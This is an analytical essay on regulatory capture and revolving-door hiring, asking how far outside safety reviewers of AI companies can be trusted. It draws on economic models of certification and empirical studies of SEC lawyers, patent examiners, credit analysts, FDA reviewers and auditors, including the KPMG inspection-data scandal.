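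A shared outlook can also work against an industry. Kwak contrasts banking regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already want to protect the environment. A reviewer who identifies with safety researchers might likewise be harder on an AI company than its own managers would be. The cultural account is very hard to test because any regulatory decision has several possible explanations, as Kwak (2016) fully concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*.

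| Account | What the company gets | Likely conduct in office | Likely conduct as a company's reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Leniency, and a signal to other officials | Goes easy on possible employers | Goes easy if more work may follow |
| Skill | Someone who knows how to find faults | Enforces hard in order to be noticed | Finds problems if the company, or a later employer, values that |
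| Access | Contacts and inside knowledge | Not especially lenient, but may favour complicated rules | Matters more to the company's dealings with government than to the review |
| Cultural | A sympathetic outlook, often without seeking it | Sincerely adopts the industry's view | Sincerely overlooks what the company overlooks |

These accounts can all be true of different people, or of one person at different times. Dal Bó's review of the research, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), treats revolving doors as one channel of influence among several, alongside lobbying with information and outright pressure. Moss and Carpenter, who edited the book containing Kwak's chapter, conclude that capture is a matter of degree and that there is no longer compelling evidence for the old claim that powerful companies inevitably get their way. A reviewer's government career is therefore not much evidence of either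 toughness or leniency, and the terms of the new job matter more.

### Reviewers who take the company's money

A former official who reviews a company for a fee is like a certifier. The AI company is the seller, and customers, investors and governments are like buyers who must rely on someone else's inspection. Even an honest certifier may have good commercial reasons to tell buyers very little.

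*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier with no competitors can often earn the most by revealing only whether quality meets a minimal standard. Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely. If the certifier passes everyone, a certified product sells for the average value, $50. Buyers assume the worst about any seller without a certificate, so every seller will pay up to $50 for one. If the certifier instead publishes each product's exact value, sellers of poor products won't apply. In a similar model from *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004), the most profitable fee would then be $25 and only half the sellers would pay it, so the certifier would earn a quarter of what it could by passing everyone.

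Many real certificates are similarly uninformative. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, which awards pass/fail labels and usually keeps the exact results confidential. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what to test and what to disclose. An announcement that a committee has reviewed a model and approved its release is this kind of certificate.

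Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But competition also lets companies shop around, and a company with something to hide will look for a lenient reviewer.

*Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) models a certifier who wants many customers. A careless certifier attracts no good sellers, and without them its approval is worthless to bad sellers too. A very strict one attracts good sellers but drives away weak ones, who expect to fail. The certifier therefore earns most with a middling reputation for accuracy, and one with a better reputation may lower its standards on purpose. A former senior vice-president of the rating agency Moody's described a deliberate effort there to build a "business-friendly" culture.

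Paying reviewers a flat fee in advance does not remove their incentive to be lenient. In Bouvard and Levy's model, the certifier collects the same fee whatever it finds, but it is still tempted to go easy on sellers to attract future customers. Competition makes certifiers stricter if each seller can use only one of them, because good sellers then choose the most accurate. If sellers can collect several certificates at once, competition makes certifiers more lenient. AI companies can use several reviewers, as OpenAI does with its board committee and outside evaluators.

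A company can find a lenient reviewer without any reviewer lowering their standards. Former officials' old reports and testimony are public, so the company can read them before choosing whom to invite. It can then appoint someone who has always been mild and will review the company sincerely.

There is also a serious argument for letting the seller pay. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out that if sellers decide whether to seek certification, buyers learn something from those who don't. If buyers had to pay for the inspection, they would learn nothing about the product from its absence. But Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier tells the truth, so their argument works only if something else keeps the certifier honest, as researchers tried to ensure with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The argument is also weaker once every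 company has a certifier. Six AI companies have now promised to hire auditors, so hiring one does little to distinguish the safe companies from the others.

### What a clean report proves

A clean report from a reviewer known to be strict can raise an outsider's confidence in a company's safety practices from 50% to 82%, but outsiders seldom know how strict a reviewer is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can account for that doubt. Suppose a strict reviewer would pass safe practices 90% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time, while a lenient reviewer would pass either kind 95% of the time. The outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that the company has hired a strict reviewer.

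A safe company then gets a clean report with probability 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91, and an unsafe company gets one with probability 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.35. A clean report therefore raises the outsider's belief that the practices are safe from 50% to 0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.35), or about 72%. If the chance of a rigorous reviewer is only 20%, the same report raises that belief to 54%.

| Chance that the reviewer is rigorous | Clean report if practices are safe | Clean report if practices are unsafe | Belief in safety after a clean report | Belief in safety after a critical report |
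|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 35% | 72% | 12% |
| 20% | 94% | 80% | 54% | 23% |

A critical report is much more informative than a clean one. Even when the outsider strongly suspects leniency, criticism lowers their estimate of the chance that the company is safe from 50% to 23%, because lenient reviewers hardly ever criticise. A clean report should also make the outsider slightly less confident that the reviewer is rigorous, from 80% to about 70% in the more favourable case.

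The example has so far assumed that safe and unsafe companies are equally likely to have a rigorous reviewer, which is unrealistic if they choose their own. Suppose that 80% of candidates are rigorous and safe companies pick at random, while unsafe companies look for leniency and end up with a rigorous reviewer only 20% of the time. An unsafe company's chance of a clean report then rises from 35% to 80%. With the same pool of candidates, a clean report now raises the outsider's belief that the company is safe to only 53%, compared with 72% before.

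Shopping for a favorable review makes a clean report less credible, even if every reviewer is rigorous. A company might commission three private reviews and publish one that came out clean. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, an unsafe company's chance of having a clean report to publish rises from 20% with one review to 49% with three. An outsider who sees a clean report and knows the company could have withheld two others should be only 67% confident that the company is safe, rather than 82%.

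An appointment without a report proves even less. The reviewer hasn't examined anything yet, so the appointment is evidence only of what kind of company would make it. If 60% of safe companies and 50% of unsafe ones would appoint a retired general, an outsider who thought a company was 50% likely to be safe should raise that estimate to about 55% after learning of the appointment.

Better terms could change that. Suppose the general's contract guarantees access to staff and documents and the right to publish. Unsafe companies would have more to fear, so perhaps only 20% of them would agree to it. If 60% of safe companies still would, the appointment alone should raise the outsider's belief that the company is safe to 75%. A clean report from a reviewer who is probably rigorous but whose terms are unknown would leave that belief lower. A company that wants credit for an appointment therefore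 has good reason to publish the contract along with the name.

### When candour pays

People who trust a famous reviewer usually reason that such a person wouldn't risk their name for a fee. *Venture Capitalist Certification in Initial Public Offerings* (Megginson and Weiss, 1991) gives three conditions that must hold for outsiders to rely on that reasoning. The certifier must have a reputation to lose by vouching for something false. That reputation must be worth more than the most anyone could gain from a single false certification. Finally, hiring the certifier must cost more for companies that have more to hide.

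Megginson and Weiss thought that venture capitalists met these conditions when companies they had backed went public. They compared 320 such companies with 320 similar ones without venture capital. The backed companies' shares rose less on the first day, and the banks that sold the shares charged less. Investors seemed to need less of a discount. But venture capitalists fund fewer than one in a hundred of the proposals they receive, so the companies they backed may have been better to begin with. The study also measured whether investors believed the venture capitalists, which doesn't prove that the belief was justified.

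A large reputation protects outsiders only if a false verdict is likely to come to light. For a reviewer who thinks purely about their own interests, candour pays when

chance of exposure × reputational loss > gain from leniency.

With a gain of $0.5 million and a loss of $3 million, the chance of exposure must be greater than one in six for the expected loss to exceed the gain. The gain includes only what depends on the verdict, such as a second contract, a seat on another board or the avoidance of a quarrel. It excludes the fee for the review if the company pays it regardless of the verdict.

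The chance of exposure can fall below one in six because exposure usually takes several steps. The unsafe practice has to cause visible harm, somebody has to find out what the reviewer saw, and the public has to blame the reviewer for missing or excusing it. Suppose the chances are 40%, 50% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The overall chance is then 10%, so the reviewer's expected loss is $0.3 million and leniency is more profitable.

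Publishing the full report would remove most of the doubt about the second step and might raise the chance of exposure to nearly 20%. The same person, with the same reputation, would then be better off being candid.

The requirement that hiring cost more for companies with more to hide is also hard to meet, because a retired official probably charges safe and unsafe companies much the same. Venture capitalists, by contrast, demand a large share of the business and often the right to replace its managers. The nearest equivalent for a safety review is to give the reviewer powers that a badly run company would be afraid to grant.

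### Reviewers near the end of their careers

Admirers say that a finished career leaves former officials free to speak. Sceptics can argue that it makes them less credible, because someone who won't be seeking more work has less to lose by leading a bad review.

Retirement may shrink both what a reviewer gains from leniency and what they lose if it is exposed. If a reviewer who plans only one more job would gain $0.1 million from leniency and lose $0.6 million from exposure, the chance of exposure still has to be greater than one in six to make candour the better choice. Being near retirement makes a reviewer more candid only if the gain shrinks by a larger proportion than the loss. That is plausible for a judge who wants no further appointments, but much less so for a retired general who is still joining company boards.

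Strausz's model supports the sceptics more than the admirers. In it, a certifier can take bribes but loses all future business once buyers discover a false certificate, which they always do. If inspections cost nothing and the certifier gets the full value of a bribe, Strausz's formula implies that honesty is possible only if the certifier values the next period's profit at 85% or more of this period's. If a bribe is worth only a tenth of its face value to the certifier, the threshold falls to about 37%. But someone who expects no further reviews has no future fees to lose, and so would stay honest in this model only if bribes were worth nothing to them.

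The model leaves out pride, conscience and the wish to be remembered well. These motives may well matter more to a former secretary of state than a consulting fee, and they last after retirement. No study seems to have directly tested whether late-career reviewers are more candid than others, so the strength of these motives is largely a matter of judgement.

A strong concern for reputation can make people timid. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argues that officials who want to serve the public may still make bad decisions to keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes hidden. She tested this on American state commissions that regulate electricity companies, and the data fitted her explanation but not the theory that the companies had captured the commissions. Her subjects were serving regulators, but a company's reviewer faces a similar problem. A harsh report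 will bring immediate complaints from the company, while a lenient one will bring complaints only if something goes wrong. A former official who cares a great deal about their reputation could give in to the company without wanting anything from it.

The field in which a reviewer earned their reputation also matters. If a retired intelligence chief approved a company's defences and a foreign government then stole its models, the failure would damage the reputation on which the chief built a career. But most people would blame the engineers if the chief approved a model that later deceived its users. That mistake would do much more harm to the reputation of someone like Paul Christiano, who made his name in alignment research.

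## Statistical studies of officials before they leave for industry

An official who hopes for an industry job might go easy on possible employers or try to impress them with tough work. Economists cannot tell from theory alone which is more common, so they have studied officials' records. They cannot see what someone hoped for, but LinkedIn profiles and professional directories often show where officials went next. Most studies compare officials who later left for industry with colleagues who stayed, on the assumption that many of those who left were already thinking about such a job.

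Many of the figures in news reports about the revolving door come from simpler studies that count how many officials moved to industry. These counts can suggest how widespread the temptation to favor a future employer is, but they don't show whether any official did so.

### Counting moves

Genevieve Kanter and Daniel Carpenter traced the careers of 766 political appointees at the US health department between 2004 and 2020. They found that 15% came directly from private industry and 32% left for it, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Study of Revolving Door in Washington Shows One-Third of HHS Appointees Leave*. They did not test whether those who left for industry had favoured anyone while in office. In Becker's Hospital Review's *One-third of HHS appointees hop to industry jobs, raising conflict-of-interest concerns*, they say the effect of these moves on the department's decisions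 still needs study, and they do not consider the moves wrong in themselves.

Vinay Prasad and Jeffrey Bien followed 55 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientists who reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reported that 15 of the 26 who left later worked or consulted for drug companies. Prasad worried that the prospect of such a job might make a reviewer "more likely to want to be agreeable". The analysis found no impropriety, according to The Scientist's *Q&A*, but it covered only people who had worked on drugs the agency approved, so it could not have shown whether those who left approved more drugs than their colleagues did. It also did not compare them with cancer specialists elsewhere, many of whom presumably end up working with drug companies too.

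Outside doctors who advise the FDA can also earn money from the industry afterwards. Piller (2018), in *Hidden Conflicts?*, traced company payments to 107 doctors who had advised the agency on 28 drugs that it approved between 2008 and 2014. Of the 107, 41 received nothing, 26 received up to $10,000 and 40 received more, seven of them over $1 million. The payments, for travel, consulting and research, came from the makers of the drugs the doctors had voted on or from competing companies. A check for conflicts of interest on the day of the vote would have missed payments that came later. But drug companies want to work with leading specialists anyway, and Piller's totals do not show what these doctors would have earned if they had voted differently or never advised the FDA.

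There is better evidence that officials plan for industry jobs, though it does not show what they do to get them. Some legal limits on what US federal employees may do after leaving apply only to those whose base salary exceeds a threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found a cluster earning just below the threshold. They concluded that these employees, mostly at agencies with broad regulatory powers, deliberately stayed below it to preserve their job options. Congressional staff responded similarly to a salary threshold for limits on lobbying, according to a summary by PoliSciData.

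Kalmenovitz and colleagues also estimated that regulators would become almost 3% more lenient if the government removed all its limits on later employment, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*. This is a fairly small effect, projected for a policy that nobody has tried. Researchers have to examine officials' decisions to find out whether officials actually skew them.

### Evidence of tougher work

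*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), which lent some support to the skill account, followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and about 31% of them later joined private law firms. Because about 93% of the cases settled, the researchers could not judge the lawyers by their victories in court. They instead recorded how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

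Lawyers who left for law firms differed little from the rest. They obtained larger sums in cases where the SEC collected any money, but their cases were no more likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The difference was clearer among lawyers whose next employer often defended clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers whose next employer had median experience in such cases, those whose next employer was at the 75th percentile had SEC cases that brought in 28% more money, were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and were 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

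Lawyers at the SEC's Washington headquarters were a partial exception, with a weaker link between joining a specialist firm and having brought cases with criminal proceedings. That would make sense if law firms also valued the connections that lawyers could build with senior officials there. But location made no difference to the other two measures, so this is at most weak evidence of an exception.

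The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. The greatest favour an official could do for a company under investigation would be to drop the matter, and the SEC does not release data on companies it investigated but did not charge. Most of the lawyers in the sample probably worked in the unit that takes cases to trial, and so became involved only after someone else had decided to proceed. The researchers tried to address the problem by looking at scandals with so much press coverage that the SEC had little choice but to act. If the lawyers who later left had been protecting companies by keeping them out of court, they might have been milder in these cases, but they were not. Michael Smallberg, of the Project On Government Oversight, was still unconvinced, and told The New York Times that his group had found contact between current and former SEC employees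 long before investigations reached litigation.

Research on banking regulators points the same way, but in much less detail. For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected about 35,000 CVs of current and former regulators from a networking website and compared staff movements with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, whereas one would expect fewer to leave at those times if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. The researchers suggest that regulators learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks, much as in the access account.

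Lucca and colleagues measured flows of workers, not the conduct of individuals, so a strict agency could lose mainly its most lenient staff and still show the same pattern. The researchers call the evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent" and say it cannot rule out distortions on a smaller scale.

Credit-rating analysts leave a better record for this kind of research than officials do. They work in the private sector, judging how likely a borrower or an investment product is to fail, and investors rely on their judgement. The banks that create these products often hire them. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. She compared analysts who rated the same type of product at the same time, and measured their accuracy mainly by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected their ratings.

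Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 5.5 percentage points, or 78%, more likely to move to a prestigious investment bank whose products Moody's rated. Because talented people might simply do more accurate work and receive better offers, Kempf also compared the same analysts when their prospects of a bank job were better and worse. Her estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of such a job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

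That is the strongest evidence that the prospect of an industry job can improve someone's work. But it comes from one company and one kind of product, in a market where later losses could reveal a bad rating, and many official decisions are never tested that way.

### Evidence of favours to a future employer

Kempf also found in the same records that optimism about a particular bank's products improved an analyst's chance of getting a job at that bank, though general optimism did not improve the chance of getting a job at a bank. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, reports that analysts also became less accurate about their future employers' products in their last year at Moody's.

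*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. It compared their ratings with other agencies' to see whether the analysts became unusually generous before changing jobs. They inflated the ratings of their future employers, but not those of the other companies they rated. The effect was about 10% of a standard deviation, which is small for any one rating. An analyst who honestly admires a company might both rate it highly and want to work there. But the ratings also became less informative when compared with the market's view of the companies' credit, which would be surprising if the analysts simply knew the companies better.

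The best evidence of favouritism by government employees comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. The office assigns applications more or less at random among examiners in the same technical field, so an examiner could not simply pick a favoured firm's easiest cases.

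Patent examiners who left approved applications from the firms that later hired them more often than applications from other firms, by 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The average approval rate was 63%. The lower estimate comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for the possibility that some examiners approve more patents in general and that some firms file better applications. It implies that an examiner would approve about eight or nine more of every 100 applications from a future employer than they otherwise would have.

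This comparison still leaves room for an innocent explanation, because an examiner might admire a firm for its good applications, approve them on merit and later apply for a job there. To test this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other law firms in the same postal district as the examiner's eventual employer, since someone looking for work in that area might have applied to them too. Examiners were also about 5 points more generous to these firms. They were on average 16 points more generous to their actual employers in years when private companies were hiring strongly, but 7.4 points more generous in weak years. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.

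The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Patents granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common though imperfect measure of an invention's importance. Examiners also narrowed these patents less. They normally added about 65 words of qualification to a patent's shortest independent claim, but about 12 to 14 fewer for a firm that later hired them.

An examiner can be lenient without a corrupt agreement and without looking incompetent. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann compare such an examiner to an academic referee who discusses a paper's weaknesses in a sophisticated way and then recommends it anyway. A safety review could likewise describe a company's problems skillfully and still conclude that none of them is serious enough to delay a release.

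The examiners who left were mostly junior staff with only a few years in the job, and supervisors approved most of their decisions with little checking. Senior officials might behave better or worse than these examiners did.

### Drug reviewers' decisions

Yang's doctoral dissertation, *The FDA Revolving Door* (2023), examined whether FDA reviewers who left for industry had judged drugs differently, a question that counts of such moves had left open. It linked 724 reviewers to 1,121 drug applications from 2009 to 2019. Of these reviewers, 142 later joined drug companies that had submitted applications in that period. Yang mostly compared these 142 with other reviewers who handled applications from the same company.

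Reviewers who later left for industry were no more likely than others to approve a drug without first rejecting it. Their reviews took about 15 days longer, on an average of 489 days, which Yang interprets as extra effort. But the drugs they approved went on to have more reports of harmful side effects, which she interprets as a sign of lax review. The longer reviews were associated with junior staff, and the additional reports of harm with senior staff such as supervisors and team leaders.

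Both interpretations are open to question. A typical application had a team of six reviewers, each responsible for a different part, so it is hard to blame a side effect on any one of them. A difficult drug might also take longer to review and cause more harm, whoever reviewed it. Yang replies that both patterns were stronger when the applicant was based near a departing reviewer's future employer or old university, which the drug's difficulty would not explain. Her data provide very little evidence about favours to actual employers, because only 32 of the 7,352 pairings of a reviewer and an application involved a company that later hired that reviewer.

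Still, Yang's dissertation goes beyond the studies of lawyers and junior examiners. It suggests that ambition may have different effects at different levels of an organisation, because junior staff can offer hard work while senior staff have more power to overlook problems. Former officials who join AI companies' safety committees usually come from the senior levels, which have been studied least. A 2024 working paper by Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang examines the career paths of senior regulators, but a study of careers can show favouritism only if it links those careers to regulatory decisions.

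### Why the results differ

Officials and analysts who hope for a job in industry often do good work, but some make exceptions for the particular organisation they want to join. The evidence for this pattern is more consistent than the research on whether staff moves have weakened the SEC, which Cox and Thomas (2019) describe as inconclusive in *Revolving Elites*.

Whether officials are lenient therefore depends largely on whether leniency would directly help a future employer. An SEC lawyer who is tough on a company does not harm the law firms that might hire her, and may even create business for them. No lawyer in the SEC study joined a firm that had opposed them in a case. A patent examiner's future employer, by contrast, is often the firm whose application the examiner is reviewing.

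| Study | Likely employer | Would leniency help that employer? | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | Law firms that defend companies | Not directly | Money collected, criminal proceedings, charges against chief executives | Tougher work by lawyers who joined specialist firms |
| Kempf | Investment banks | Yes, on their own products | Later corrections to ratings | Better accuracy overall, with signs of favouritism towards particular banks |
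| Cornaggia and colleagues | Companies that the analyst rated | Yes | Differences from other agencies' ratings | Slightly inflated ratings for future employers only |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Law firms that file patents | Yes | Approvals, scope and later citations | More and weaker patents for future employers |
| Yang | Drug companies | Yes, but few reviewers joined one whose drug they had reviewed | Approvals, length of review and reports of side effects | Longer reviews, but more reports of harm |

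Government testers of AI models resemble the patent examiners more than the SEC lawyers. They might test the most advanced models of only a few companies, which are also among their most obvious future employers. No study seems to have examined whether this affects their tests, and the small number of testers would make one difficult. But the comparison is a reason to worry more that a tester will be lenient towards a particular company than towards the industry in general.

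The visibility of a decision also matters, as does whether it can be traced to one person. Letters from the patent office name the examiner and the law firm on the cover, so each knows who the other is, but the public rarely looks at them. An examiner can therefore do a favour that the firm will notice and hardly anyone else will. Credit ratings are public, and an analyst who gets too many wrong may lose the reputation that attracts employers. At the FDA, one reviewer cannot easily push through an approval that the rest of the team opposes, but can review their own part of the application less strictly. That could explain why Yang found no increase in direct approvals but more reports of harm later.

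In a private safety review, the company sees how each reviewer behaved, while outsiders see at most a final report with every reviewer's name on it. In this respect, the review may be more like a patent application than a credit rating.

The choice of measure can also change the result. Large penalties show that an SEC lawyer was aggressive, but not that the penalties were right. Patents from examiners who later left received about 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, after separating out those granted to future employers. The leavers would therefore seem better than their colleagues if judged only by the average quality of their work, and captured if judged only by their future employers' patents, and both views would be partly right.

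AI safety has no measure as convenient as later citations or corrections to credit ratings. If a reviewer clears a model and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been safe, or the company may have been lucky. Counting the problems in a report is no better, since a reviewer who wants to look tough can list many small ones.

### A record in office as a credential

Companies that appoint a former official usually cite the person's record, and these studies give outsiders some reason to take such a record seriously. Officials who go into industry are not generally the weakest or most lenient, and the SEC study suggests that some employers prefer the tough ones. Having worked in industry before government is not a bad sign either. In a smaller sample from the same study, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms were no softer or tougher than others.

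An official's general record is weak evidence of how they treated a particular company. An examiner could deserve a reputation for careful work and still have favoured one law firm. For an AI company's reviewer, the useful part of the record is what the person decided about that company and its closest rivals. Most generals and diplomats never made such decisions, so their records cannot show whether they favoured the company or were independent of it.

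Even a relevant record is usually too short to reveal a bias. If an examiner decided 25 applications from a future employer, about 16 would succeed at the average approval rate. Favouritism as large as the lowest estimate in the patent study would raise that to about 18, but chance alone often produces a difference of two or three. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect the bias because they had a million applications, far more than one person's career provides.

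The last year in office deserves the closest look. The analysts Kempf studied became less accurate about their future employers shortly before they left. An older study of members of the US Federal Communications Commission, which Lucca and colleagues cite, found that those who later worked in the industry voted in its favour more often in their final year. The SEC evidence is mixed. Lawyers in their last year were less likely to charge chief executives, but comparing the same lawyers' earlier and later cases showed no clear change. Only 15 lawyers had enough cases for that comparison. If officials do favour industry in their last year, a recusal that begins when they accept a job starts too late to prevent it.

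A measured record of accuracy is better evidence than a reputation for toughness because it shows that the person can tell good work from bad, but few former officials have one. Useful evidence would include how often someone's past warnings about a technology proved correct and whether they also gave reassurances that proved wrong. A company is likely to mention the warnings but not the reassurances.

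All these studies measure officials' conduct while another organisation paid their salary and an industry job was only a possibility. Even a good record in office therefore cannot show how someone will behave when the company is paying them. An official who is tough in order to attract employers no longer has that reason to be tough once one of them makes an offer.

An official's skill at finding faults does not determine how they will use it later. The SEC lawyers with the toughest records tended to join firms that specialised in defending companies against the SEC.

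## Statistical studies of companies after they hire former officials

Researchers can compare a company before and after it hires a former official. This evidence is closer to the situation of a company safety review than evidence from an official's time in government, because the company is paying the person. But most of the people in these studies became directors, executives or senior staff, and the studies do not separately analyze those hired to review the company.

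Companies also choose when to hire. Many look for a former official after a bad inspection or a large fine, or when they expect to do more business with the government. Changes that follow the hire might therefore have happened without it, and researchers have put much of their effort into ruling that out.

### Banks that became less risky

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster studied American financial companies whose directors and top executives had worked for a financial regulator. When a company announced such a hire between 2001 and 2015, its shares rose that day by an average of 0.6% more than its industry's. The figure was 0.8% for board members and the three most senior executives. Other changes among the top three executives brought no such rise.

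For a bank worth $10 billion, 0.6% is $60 million, so investors evidently valued these hires. They may have expected better management, gentler treatment by regulators, or both, and the share price doesn't show which.

The companies also became less risky. In the quarter after the hire, company-specific share-price volatility was lower by about 7.5% of its average. Companies reduced their borrowing relative to their size, and some kept more money in the business by cutting dividends. Companies that employed a former regulator were more likely to have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee. Most of these effects were stronger when the hire came from an agency that monitors how much risk banks take, such as the Federal Reserve, than from one that polices markets, such as the SEC.

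Shive and Forster also looked for signs that regulators were rewarding companies for hiring their former colleagues, or that companies were rewarding regulators for past leniency. In either case, one would expect fewer fines and enforcement actions around the time of the hire. They found very little sign of this in the two years before and after, and concluded only that any trading of favours was "not flagrant". They could count only public actions, so their study has the same limitation as the one of SEC lawyers.

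Risk may have fallen because the new executive saw dangers that colleagues had missed and persuaded them to act. Or the board may have already decided to make the bank safer, perhaps because its regulator insisted, and hired the executive to carry out that decision. In that case, another competent person might have done just as well.

Three comparisons help separate these explanations. Risk did not fall when companies hired executives with no regulatory experience, or when they hired from an agency that did not regulate them. It also did not fall when a company's chief executive gained regulatory experience by being elected to the board of a regional Federal Reserve bank. In that case, the company gained the experience without deciding to seek it. Shive and Forster conclude that companies hire their former regulators when they see a need to reduce risk.

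That is plausible, and the speed of the change supports it. A board can cut a dividend at one meeting, while a new executive would probably need more than three months to change how a bank lends. But the comparison with elected chief executives is less decisive than it looks, because attending a Federal Reserve bank's board meetings does not teach someone what a bank examiner knows. The new hires may still have made the board's decision more effective.

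Hiring a former official could be a good sign about an AI company, even if the official contributed little, if the appointment mainly reflects a decision to become safer. But the banks in this study had regulators who could punish them if they changed nothing, and AI companies mostly have no such regulators. The retired generals and diplomats who join AI companies also did not regulate them, and banks that made hires of that kind did not become less risky.

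### Better audits or better inspection results

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies. It examines a sample of each firm's audits and publishes the serious deficiencies it finds, which are cases where the firm did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. After a series of poor inspection results in the early 2010s, the large firms began to hire many of the PCAOB's staff.

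Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, examined whether hiring from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, helped audit firms. An early version of their study, described in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, used LinkedIn to identify 104 people who had moved from inspection work at the PCAOB to senior posts at the 11 largest firms, and compared these moves with the results of 2,361 inspections. Firms typically hired one such person in the 18 months after an inspection. A firm with about 16 deficiencies, rather than the more usual nine, hired roughly one more.

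The firms that hired more of these people later had fewer deficiencies. The improvement came in the year after the hire, which suggests that the newcomers were training colleagues and changing procedures, since inside information about coming inspections would have helped sooner. Hiring from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules, was not linked to better inspection results, so general accounting expertise does not seem to explain the improvement.

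Even with that comparison, the improvement could be due to chance. A firm with an unusually bad inspection will probably do better next time, whoever it hires. Firms hired former PCAOB staff after bad inspections but did not follow the same pattern when hiring from the accounting standards board, so a recovery by chance would appear only among firms that hired from the PCAOB.

The published study found no significant link between the number of former PCAOB staff hired and improvement in audit quality. Hendricks and colleagues concluded that these hires knew how to perform and document an audit to satisfy inspectors, which did not necessarily make the clients' accounts more reliable.

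Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex (2024) were more positive in *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?*. George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) reports that clients of firms that had hired from the PCAOB corrected their published accounts less often. Among clients more likely to misstate their accounts, reported profits also stayed closer to cash flow, auditors judged internal controls more accurately, and audit fees were higher. Practitioners told the researchers that PCAOB staff see the methods of many firms, while a partner who has spent a whole career at one firm may know only that firm's methods.

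The two studies conflict, and neither is conclusive. Fewer corrections may mean that clients made fewer errors or that nobody found the errors. Higher fees may pay for more work or reflect a higher price for the same work. But if former PCAOB staff help mainly with the riskiest clients, as Krishnan and colleagues found on most of their measures, a study that averages over all clients could easily miss the benefit.

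Like these inspectors, someone who leaves CAISI for an AI company would know what the government looks for and which weaknesses its tests tend to miss. The company could use that knowledge to make its models safer in general, or to prepare them for those particular tests.

### The leak at KPMG

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, cheated by using people it had hired from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to learn about the board's confidential inspection plans. The plans included lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB would review, according to prosecutors in *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). KPMG then altered past audit work, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The firm's annual inspection results improved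 substantially, according to FindKnowDo's *Accounting Firm Settles SEC Charges of Using Stolen Data*.

Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018 and eventually obtained convictions against all of them. David Middendorf, KPMG's former national managing partner for audit quality, and Jeffrey Wada, a former PCAOB employee, went to trial. Investment Executive reported that the court convicted both of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it, but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the United States. In October 2019 a judge sentenced Wada to nine months in prison for passing inspection secrets to KPMG, according to Law360's *USA v. Middendorf et al*. Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector who had joined KPMG, pleaded guilty and served eight months.

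KPMG paid $50 million in June 2019 to settle the SEC's charges that it had cheated in a review. The SEC also found that many KPMG auditors had cheated on internal training exams by sharing answers and manipulating the results. The settlement required KPMG to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics and integrity controls. The PCAOB (2022) later fined KPMG's former vice chair of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved.

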